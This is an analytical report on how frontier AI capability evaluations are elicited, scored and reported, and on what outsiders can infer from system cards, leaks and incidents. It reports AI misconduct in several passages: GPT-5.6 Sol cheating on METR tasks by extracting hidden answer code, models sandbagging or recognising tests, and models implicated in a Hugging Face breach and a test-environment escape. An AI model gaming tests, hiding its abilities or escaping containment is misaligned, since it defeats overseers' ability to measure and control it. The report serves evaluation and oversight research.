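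The objection is weaker for misuse. To judge whether criminals could use a model, testers only need to get at least as much out of it as criminals could. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle, though they think current testing falls well short. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends the same standard, with effort matched to the likely attacker's resources. Attackers get better at using a model after its release, so the group also suggests leaving a margin for new techniques or treating a result as valid only for a limited time. Neither precaution covers a model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no human tester found.

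### The same model under weak and strong elicitation

In 2024, METR found that differences in elicitation changed results on certain multi-step tasks much more than differences between model versions did, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities.

When a model refuses a test task, the test can miss an ability that a determined user could still reach. For this reason, Anthropic ran some of its tests on a version of Mythos 5 without safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers keep such "low-refusal" versions for testing, and possibly train them further in the dangerous subject being tested.

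The harness, the software that presents the test to the model and carries out its actions, can matter just as much. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment on unfamiliar puzzle games. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI built a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

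OpenAI already used these settings in ChatGPT and its coding product, so ordinary customers had a stronger version of the model than the benchmark measured. OpenAI looked for a fault because the scores seemed too low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. A company has less reason to look for a fault when a low score on a bioweapons test lets it release its model on time.

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, later tested GPT-6 Astra with both the standard harness and one that used OpenAI's own memory features. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, and 96.7% to 99.9% with the other. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000, so spending more on a test doesn't guarantee better elicitation.

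ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the standard harness, which tests every company's model under the same conditions. But a capability threshold concerns what one model can do when skilled people use it, so the higher score is the relevant one.

A model's score also depends on how much computing it is allowed for each task. At the UK's AI Security Institute, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues measured this effect in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far larger budgets of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) than testers usually allow. Each model ran every task ten times and could submit many answers in a run. In half the runs, the testers told it each answer's score.

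| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

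The two large gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics result rests on only 12 problems. The gains on software were small partly because the budgets were already large. Hacking is more worrying because, on a separate set of 71 exercises, all ten models the institute tested were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token limit, so the institute didn't find out how good they could get.

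A test result can also depend on how the tester divides the computing budget. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same budget into ten short, separate runs and counted the best result, the share of good answers on the medical test rose from 50% to 78%. A tester who had only raised the budget for a single run would have seen almost no change and might have concluded that the models had reached their limit.

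Counting the best of several answers is fair only if a user could tell which answer was best. A hacker usually can, because the attack either works or doesn't. A novice with ten laboratory protocols may not know which to follow. Extra attempts should therefore count for more in a hacking assessment than in a biological one.

McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks. A developer that tests every new model with the same budget may underestimate each one by more than the last, even though keeping the budget constant looks like good scientific practice.

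### Ten attempts, and 20 failures

Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a task. If testers give it one try, it has a 10% chance of passing. If they give it ten independent tries and count any success as a pass, it has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10). A developer could truthfully report either number, but only the second would exceed a 50% threshold.

The calculation assumes that every try has the same 10% chance of success. If the 10% is instead an average over ten tasks, of which the model always solves one and never solves the others, more tries won't lead it to solve any more tasks. Testers can show which case applies by publishing results for each task.

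A model that fails all 20 independent trials can still have a true success rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate is p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)^20, which stays above 5% until p reaches 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. A model at that rate would succeed at least once in ten tries about 78% of the time, so an attacker who can retry could use it quite reliably.

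More trials help, up to a point. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if 520 prompts produce no harmful answer, the true rate is below 0.57% at the same confidence level. That helps rule out common failures, but if the true rate were one in a thousand, 520 prompts would still produce no harmful answer 59% of the time. Rates that low matter when attempts are easy to automate, since an attacker who made a thousand attempts at those odds would succeed at least once about 63% of the time.

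The number of trials needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur imagines a regulator who starts with even odds that a model is unsafe and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. To convince that regulator that the model's harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1%, a developer would need 915 prompts without a harmful answer. To convince the regulator that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%, the developer would need 9,204.

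All these figures assume independent trials, and real tests often break that assumption. Test writers tend to produce many versions of the same question, and a model that fails one version will probably fail the next. If prompts come in groups of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, 250 prompts provide about as much information as 74 independent ones. Kaur counts an expert's full day of a hundred attempts, each adjusted based on the last, as one trial.

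A clean result also means little unless the same procedure would have found the ability in a model that had it. Kaur, who works in a security company's research lab, recommends a positive control, which means running the procedure on a reference model that definitely has the ability. Suppose, for illustration, that the procedure succeeds with 90% of models that have the ability and gives a false alarm with 10% of models that lack it. A negative result is then nine times as likely if the model lacks the ability as if it has it. If the false-alarm rate were 85%, perhaps because the experts running the procedure could do most of the work themselves, a negative result would be only one and a half times as likely. The advice is sound, and Kaur believes that developers routinely build such reference models but almost never report the results.

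When a system card says that testers did "not observe" a capability, they may have made 20 attempts or 2,000, using a procedure that finds the ability nearly always or hardly ever. Even a tight statistical bound applies only to the set-up that produced it. Thousands more runs of GPT-4 Turbo with its original scaffolding would only have made the estimate of about 5% more precise. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests generally can't yet rule out a given harmful capability. "Not observed" can support a decision to release a model if the reader knows how hard the testers tried, but it can't establish that the model lacks the ability.

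### When the model cheats

A developer also has to decide what counts as a success. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

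METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) when it counted the cheating attempts as failures, which is its usual practice. The estimate was 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours) when it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

With a hypothetical capability threshold of 40 hours, or one working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall short if the developer counted cheating attempts as failures, but would cross the threshold if the developer discarded those attempts or counted them as successes. The model and its answers would be the same in all three cases. A developer that chose its scoring rule after seeing the results could therefore choose whether the model crossed the threshold.

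Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task properly. Scoring it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The choice between these rules also depends on what the threshold is for, because a model that finds a way to steal the answers has shown some skill at hacking, even if it has shown none at the programming task.

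METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so the two higher estimates far exceed the length of any task the model attempted. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but it based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied.

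The best remedy would be to repair the tasks and run them again. Otherwise, a developer should choose the scoring rule in advance and also publish the result under the alternative rules, as METR did. The developer would still have some discretion, because it would choose the wording of prompts and instructions, which METR believes can affect how often a model cheats.

### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

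The statistics are also valid only if the model is not sandbagging. Sandbagging can result from careless training as well as from intent. A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that it is taking a test, can sandbag on its own initiative. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. A model can recognise a test and still do its best, so this isn't evidence of sandbagging.

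In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) examined how well testers can detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on some tests, and three were honest but had odd habits that might arouse suspicion. A second team, which didn't know which models were sandbagging, had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity. It classified one model correctly, missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly accused all three honest ones.

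The investigators then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed but still classified only two of the five models correctly, which is worse than guessing. Training worked much better for undoing the underperformance than for detecting it. Training on a single correct worked example from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, though examples from other tests didn't do this reliably.

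The study's failure rate is not a reliable estimate for real models. The study had one team of investigators and ten models, five of them from an easier practice round, and both sandbaggers in the main round came from the same base model. The sandbaggers were trained to hide their abilities, which may make them harder to catch than a model that reasons its way into sandbagging and leaves traces of that reasoning. Training may also have recovered their hidden abilities more easily than it would in real sandbaggers. Still, the study shows that a determined developer could plausibly get an underperforming model past competent investigators.

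Training on worked examples also improved some of the honest models, so it was a poor way to identify sandbaggers. This hardly matters when deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If a model scores 30% before training on one example and 70% after, the developer should use the 70%, whether or not the model had been sandbagging. But the improvement alone doesn't prove that the developer arranged the low score, because it could also come from ordinary learning.

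The method also needs correct answers to train on. Barnett and Thiergart point out that testers can't supply them for abilities beyond human knowledge or for threats nobody has thought of. A threshold for novel weapons, such as Anthropic's CB-2, is partly about those abilities.

Sandbagging would also undermine the earlier calculation. If a model recognises a test and decides to underperform throughout, its 20 failures reflect one decision rather than 20 independent trials, so the 14% limit no longer holds. Testing the procedure on a cooperative reference model wouldn't reveal this problem.

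METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had noticed the misconduct and shared it, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A well-behaved model and a well-disguised one could therefore produce the same test results. METR says that telling them apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release doesn't provide.

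### What a report should state about elicitation

Kaur's review of nine public documents from frontier developers found that almost none of the results came with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials. Stelling and colleagues found similar gaps in a safety framework that they otherwise scored fairly well on elicitation. It listed sensible techniques, including further training and extra tools, but didn't say what resources it assumed attackers would have. To judge whether elicitation was adequate, a reader needs to know:

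- which version of the model the testers used, how often it refused, and what further training they gave it
- which tools and harness it had, and whether customers get better ones
- the computing allowed for each attempt, and the scores at several budgets, so that the reader can see whether they were still rising
- the number of tasks, attempts and successes, how many attempts were independent, and whether the model learned which answers were correct
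- the scoring rule, when the developer chose it, and the results if cheating counts differently
- how often the same procedure found the ability in a model known to have it
- which attackers the testers meant to match, and why their effort was enough
- the date of the test, and when the developer will repeat it.

Most of this information is already in the developer's files, and publishing it would reveal little about how to misuse a model. The exact prompts and training methods are riskier to publish, because a method that brings out a dangerous ability in a test could also help an attacker. A developer could show those to a trusted reviewer and publish the rest.

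For the 20-attempt example, "not observed" could then become: "The model succeeded in none of 20 independent attempts, with refusals removed, full tools and 10 million tokens per attempt. A model known to have the ability succeeded in nine of ten attempts under the same procedure. Under these conditions, the true success rate could be as high as 14%."

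## What outsiders can infer from public information

Outsiders can look for unreported capability milestones without the developer's help. They can check its system cards for gaps, test its released models, estimate how far ahead its unreleased models are, and watch for leaks and incidents. These methods all rely on information or models available outside the company, so they work worst on a model the company has never mentioned.

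### Reading system cards for gaps

It is easier to notice what a system card leaves out with a list of what it should contain. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up such a list after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. STREAM is short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Its first version covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, on chemical and biological weapons. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

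| Group | What the reader looks for | What a gap could conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test stands for, the results that would indicate it or rule it out, a sample question | A test of the wrong skill |
| Construction and scoring | The number and type of questions, who or what graded the answers | Unreasonably harsh marking |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, its safeguards, the prompts and tools | Refusals or poor tools that lowered the score |
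| Performance | Averages or best scores, margins of error, number of runs | One weak run out of several |
| Baseline | How well people did on the same test, and who they were | A modest-looking score that beats experts |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, any disagreements | A pass mark chosen afterwards |

Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer leave them out of the system card, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the card.

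STREAM grades how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. A developer could get full marks for accurately describing a bad test, or a low score for saying little about an excellent one. A low score therefore means that readers can't tell from the card whether the developer's conclusion is right; it isn't evidence that the model is dangerous.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two of the researchers graded the report separately, then all three settled the disagreements. They also sent their grades to the companies for comment.

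OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. A developer that copied the best practices from all three reports would have at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, eight of them fully. Many of the omissions were therefore the kinds of details that a competitor had already published without apparent harm.

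None of the three companies met the remaining seven criteria. Most notably, none printed a sample question, described its elicitation in full, or stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic, for example, reported a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons without showing one, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project. The lack of a sample question should be the easiest problem to fix. The companies' own industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, recommends one example per benchmark, with dangerous details removed, in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*.

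Outsiders can sometimes supply a comparison that a developer's report leaves out. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not how well it performed by any other standard. Reed and colleagues looked up how human experts had done on the same six tests. The model beat the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one of the six tests, so that comparison favors the model. Still, the original report gave readers no indication that the scores were near expert level.

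Three reports from three months are a small sample, and all three graders had helped write the standard. The grades also predate California's SB 53 and every 2026 system card. They are better evidence of which details developers tend to leave out than of how any company reports today.

A card can also leave out who did the testing and on what terms. *Audit Cards* (2025), a separate review of evaluation reports, found that most omit the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and how much access to the model they had.

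### Whether the results support the conclusion

A card can report many test results without giving readers a reason to believe its conclusion. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, made this criticism in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (AI Lab Watch, June 2025). His main complaint was that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published results in which their models often performed well, then declared the models safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

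OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI considered the fourth nearly too easy to be useful. The company concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but didn't explain why these scores meant o3 had not yet reached that point. Anthropic gave even less evidence on hacking. It wrote that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, but gave no figures. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three.

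Stein-Perlman claimed only that the reports failed to support their conclusions. That holds even though a company may have good reasons it didn't publish, and even though high marks on a biology exam don't make a model a competent weapons adviser. He agreed with Meta, for example, that the model it tested lacked dangerous hacking abilities, but he thought Meta's tests hadn't shown this. Meta had used very weak elicitation, and other researchers later got far higher scores, probably in the GPT-4 Turbo retest that Barnett and Thiergart cite.

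He also found an omission that is visible only when the system cards are compared. Anthropic had reported that one set of biology tests was saturated for Sonnet 3.7, meaning that the model scored too close to the maximum for the tests to rule anything out. In its report on Claude 4, Anthropic neither repeated the warning nor mentioned that it had given one. Anyone can do this check in an afternoon with two public documents, and it works best when the company was candid in the earlier one.

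Stein-Perlman called his examples of poor elicitation cherry-picked and said that the public evidence didn't allow a systematic analysis. But Reed and colleagues, using a checklist, also found that none of the three companies properly stated what would have changed its conclusions. Both critiques drew on reports from the same season and the same companies, so their agreement is stronger evidence about those reports than about the industry.

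Reporting has improved in places since then. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a company-by-company comparison from November, credits an Anthropic card with describing the test set-up, human and AI baselines, and the levels that would rule a danger in or out. Anthropic went further with Mythos 5 in June 2026, when it explained which trials counted for and against concluding that the model had crossed the company's novel-weapons threshold. Readers can dispute that reasoning, which they couldn't do with most of the 2025 reports. SB 53 also requires large developers in California to disclose some of this information.

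The gaps haven't closed, though. Kaur's 2026 review still found almost no results with exact counts of both failures and trials. Developers also now make claims that are harder to support, increasingly relying on alignment assessments (tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends) to argue that a capable model is safe to use. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, argued in a 2026 critique that these assessments are less reliable than system cards and risk reports suggest. Its reasons include that models probably recognise the tests, that elicitation is weak and that models may be sandbagging.

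Watchdog groups have based complaints about specific models on gaps in those models' system cards. But outsiders can spot such gaps only if there is a card, and a company doesn't have to write one for a model it doesn't release.

### Testing a model after its release

Once a model is on sale, outsiders can measure it and compare their results with the developer's. For example, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, published scores for GPT-6 Astra within days of its release and put it six points above GPT-5.6 Sol on a general index. A general index can reveal a jump between models, but assessing a particular danger requires a test closer to the threshold.

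SecureBio, a biosecurity group, found an improvement in OpenAI's o3 that OpenAI's testing had missed. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor, o1, an early version of SecureBio's test on solving problems in virology experiments, and both scored 59%. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer, while SecureBio recommends asking for every correct answer, which is much harder. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, according to Reed and colleagues. Both models may have hit the ceiling of the easier version. SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI hadn't ignored it. The retest didn't establish that o3 had crossed a threshold.

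Independent scores can also reveal weak elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got 0.21 from one version of Claude Sonnet and 0.24 from the next. Stein-Perlman pointed out that METR had already got 0.51 from the older version. The difference between the two testers was ten times the difference between the two models. Anthropic said its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's but, according to Stein-Perlman, didn't explain why. If the tasks were the same, a reader would have to assume that the newer model could also do much better than 0.24.

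A high independent score is more informative than a low one. If outsiders get a model to do something its developer reported it couldn't do, the developer's conclusion was wrong or is out of date. If they fail, the model's safeguards may have blocked them, and companies keep adjusting those safeguards after release. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on a test of refusals changed from one day to the next. A biology retest of a commercial model therefore partly measures the filters in place at the time. Testers avoid part of this problem with open-weight models, which they can download and run without the company's filters.

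Outside test results are also harder to interpret when they come months after the developer's own. Suppose a developer tests a model in March and it scores 40, where 60 would be cause for concern, and outsiders get 65 from the same model in October. The developer may have tested it badly, or October's tools may be better than any that existed in March. To tell which, the outsiders would have to repeat the test with tools that were available in March. Even if newer tools explained the whole difference, the outsiders could fairly ask why the developer hadn't left a margin for better tools.

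Retesting comes too late when a model crosses a capability threshold well before release. In the earlier example of a model that crosses a biology threshold on 1 February and goes on sale on 1 August, outsiders can't start testing until the model has had the ability for six months. Some models are never released to the public. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners in April 2026 and didn't plan to make it generally available, so almost nobody else could check its scores.

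### Estimating how far ahead the unreleased models are

If models improve at a steady pace and companies hold each one back for a known time, outsiders can estimate how far unreleased models are ahead of public ones. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. In a separate analysis, it estimated a rise of about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before then.

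At 14 to 15 points a year, a three-month lag would put the best unreleased model about 3.5 to 3.75 points ahead of the best released one. This is nearly half the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which are about 8 points apart.

A three-month lag between unreleased and public models is close to the limit of what Epoch AI's index can measure. At 14 or 15 points a year, it would be a gap of just under 4 points. Epoch's 90% interval for o3 is about 3 points wide (145.3 to 148.5), and its interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro is nearly 5 points wide. Converting months to points is also only approximate. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. At the same yearly rate, that should be a gap of about 5 points, but Epoch puts the average at 8. If the ratio for open models applied to unreleased ones, a three-month lag would mean a gap of 6 points.

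The lag varies a lot. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives dates or durations for three models, and Buck Shlegeris's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* gives one for o1. The last column shows how much progress each lag would represent at the recent pace.

| Model | What the lag measures | Lag | Points at 14 to 15 a year |
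|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Internal use and testing before release | About 6 months | 7 to 7.5 |
| o1 | Earliest known date of the project to release | About 10 months | 11.7 to 12.5 |
| GPT-5 | METR's access to release | At least 3 weeks | At least 0.8 to 0.9 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal availability to announcement | 6 weeks | 1.6 to 1.7 |

The starting points differ, so the lags aren't strictly comparable. The figure for GPT-5 is a minimum because OpenAI may have been testing the model before it gave METR access. For GPT-4, the last column overstates the gap at the time, since models were then improving by about 8 points a year and six months would have added about 4 points. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) adds that Anthropic apparently used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 internally before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5, but gives no durations.

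The estimate assumes that the unreleased model is on the trend line, which makes it poorly suited to detecting a milestone. On that trend, six weeks of Mythos Preview would have added less than 2 points, an ordinary update. But Anthropic described the model as a step change, and claimed in a leaked draft that it scored "dramatically higher" than Claude Opus 4.6 in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. The index also averages over many skills, so a model could cross a hacking threshold while its overall score barely moved.

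Shlegeris, who works at Redwood Research, guessed that an outsider would have to see about two and a half months into the future to know as much as an employee of an AI company. Staff he asked gave a similar median answer. The estimate covers everything useful for safety, including training methods and how colleagues behave under pressure, and he is better connected than most outsiders. On capabilities alone, he thought employees no longer had much of a head start, because competition pushes companies to release models soon after testing them.

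He also expects the lead to grow again if one company gets far enough ahead to feel safe holding its models back. Many researchers seem to expect something similar. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, of 20 interviewees who clearly answered the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research private and a fifth expected a public release. One thought that companies would train a large model, keep it, and sell smaller models trained on its output. Outsiders would then see only the weaker models, and even a perfect measurement of those would understate what the large one could do.

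Even a constant lag would matter more if progress sped up. If the pace doubled to 28 or 30 points a year, a three-month lag would equal 7 to 7.5 points, nearly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a large gap makes it more likely that AI will advance faster than society can understand and respond to it.

The estimate is useful mainly as a reminder that the best released model is not the best one that exists. It can't identify a company that has crossed a capability threshold. Records of computing use could show whether a company had trained an undeclared model, but outsiders can't see those records without the company's cooperation.

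### Announcements, leaks and incidents

Companies sometimes reveal an unreleased model to get credit for what it did. In 2025, OpenAI announced that an internal model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The public learned of this ability long before a model that had it was on sale. But companies choose which results to announce, and they have more reason to publicize a mathematics medal than an ability to design pathogens. Announcements therefore give early notice of impressive abilities but little notice of alarming ones, unless an ability is both.

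Outsiders sometimes learn about unreleased models from accidental leaks. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March 2026 that Anthropic had left a draft announcement of Claude Mythos in a public data store, with nearly 3,000 other unpublished files. Anthropic blamed human error in setting up its publishing software. In the draft, it described the model as far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. The company confirmed that it was testing its most capable model yet, with "meaningful advances" in cybersecurity.

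The public learned about Mythos 12 days before the official announcement and about a month after Anthropic's staff got access. The draft was marketing text without test scores, and on its own it might have been exaggerated or described an abandoned plan. Anthropic's confirmation made it good evidence that the model existed and that the company considered it a large advance. The draft wasn't evidence of underreporting, since Anthropic was already preparing to publish.

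The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 revealed an unreleased model through its behaviour. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and could tell that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but could not identify the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face had better evidence than any other outsider was likely to get, yet it couldn't tell who had built the model or whether it was already on sale.

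In its 21 July statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model, both with reduced safeguards for a hacking test. A week later, it added that the second model was an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. Readers of the first statement might reasonably have waited for a release and a system card, but a prototype that stays inside the company gets neither.

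The public learned from the breach and the two statements that OpenAI had a model more capable than its best product, and that the models involved could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in real systems. It didn't learn how much of the attack each model had carried out, how the prototype scored on any test, or when staff first noticed its hacking ability. The breach strongly suggested that a dangerous capability existed, but it gave little evidence about whether OpenAI had failed to report one.

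Incidents also give a skewed picture of the capabilities companies have developed. Outsiders notice a model that escapes a test and attacks someone, but not an equally capable model that was better contained. A biological capability might never produce a visible incident unless someone misused it.

### How much one sign proves

Most of these signs also appear at companies with nothing to hide. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much that matters. The numbers in the following example are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

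Suppose that, before looking at any evidence, an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a company has an unreported crossing. Then a sign appears, such as a vague section in a system card where the previous card was detailed. Suppose the same sign would appear in 60% of cases with a hidden crossing and in 20% of cases without one. The probability of a hidden crossing is now:

(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.06 ÷ 0.24 = 25%

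In a hundred such cases, ten would involve an unreported milestone, and six of those would show the sign. Of the other 90, 18 would show it too. An outsider who accused every company with the sign would be wrong 18 times out of 24. But a 25% chance of an unreported milestone is high enough to justify asking the company when it ran the test and what the score was, since a company with nothing to hide could answer with little effort.

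The absence of a sign isn't very reassuring either. Four of the ten hidden crossings and 72 of the other 90 cases would show no sign, so the probability of a hidden crossing would fall from 10% to about 5%.

Reducing false alarms improves a sign more than catching every case does. If the sign appeared in all hidden crossings and still in 20% of other cases, the probability would rise only to 36%. If it appeared in 60% of hidden crossings but only 2% of other cases, the probability would rise to 77%. A missing sample question proves little because none of the three companies that Reed and colleagues studied printed one, so its absence can't distinguish one company from another. An independent score far above the developer's, on the same model with the same tools, should be much rarer at a company that tested properly.

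Several independent signs can together make a strong case. A second sign of the same strength would raise the probability from 25% to 50%, and a third to 75%. But signs often aren't independent. The day before OpenAI named its models in the Hugging Face breach, it had described a separate incident in which a pre-release model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, as Axios reported. If both incidents involved the same prototype, or if OpenAI disclosed both because it had just started looking harder, an outsider who treated them as independent would be counting much of the same evidence twice.

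## Disputes over whether developers' assessments were complete

Outsiders have publicly accused developers over several gaps in their documents. Many of these accusations come from the Midas Project, a nonprofit whose Watchtower dashboard tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent breaches of them. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher sets out the project's case against four developers. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major American developers promised world leaders that they would maintain safety frameworks and follow them. Since January 2026, SB 53 has also required large developers in California to follow the frameworks they publish.

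The Midas Project made the accusation in most of these disputes, and in some of them the developer's text is less strict than the accusation implies.

### Whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed more safeguards

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model with a High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. In cybersecurity, a High rating can also trigger misalignment safeguards, which protect against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages research or hides its abilities. The dispute is about when OpenAI must have these safeguards in place. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis written before the dispute and without a particular model in mind, a High cyber rating would "probably" trigger the safeguards if OpenAI used the model internally on a large scale.

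OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model the company treated as having High cyber capability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model qualified, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. These covered competition puzzles, attacks on web applications, and complete attacks on a simulated network.

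OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex too inconsistent for a High rating. On the web application test, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and its successor scored 90%. OpenAI ran each of the 34 challenges three times, so the difference was about three runs out of 102. A company that wanted to avoid a High rating could have dismissed a gap that small.

OpenAI's critics objected to a statement in the same card that the company needs misalignment safeguards only if High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and would make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions. It had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact. It acknowledged that this monitoring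 would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal deployment.

The Midas Project noticed the problem by comparing the card with the framework, and within days it accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. It argued that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked autonomy, since the company's previous, weaker model already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Gallagher reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler came to the same view.

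OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy on proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

OpenAI has a point about the wording, since a reader with nothing at stake had already written "probably". But OpenAI could have clarified the rule in November 2025, when it wrote in the system card for an earlier model, *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, that it expected its models to reach High in cybersecurity soon. Instead, it announced the narrower reading in the system card for the first model that benefited from it.

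OpenAI also applied different standards to the two parts of its rule. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that level of capability. For autonomy, it admitted that it had no robust test, relied on substitutes, and took the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. If it had applied the cybersecurity standard to long-range autonomy, the safeguards might have been required even under its own reading of the framework.

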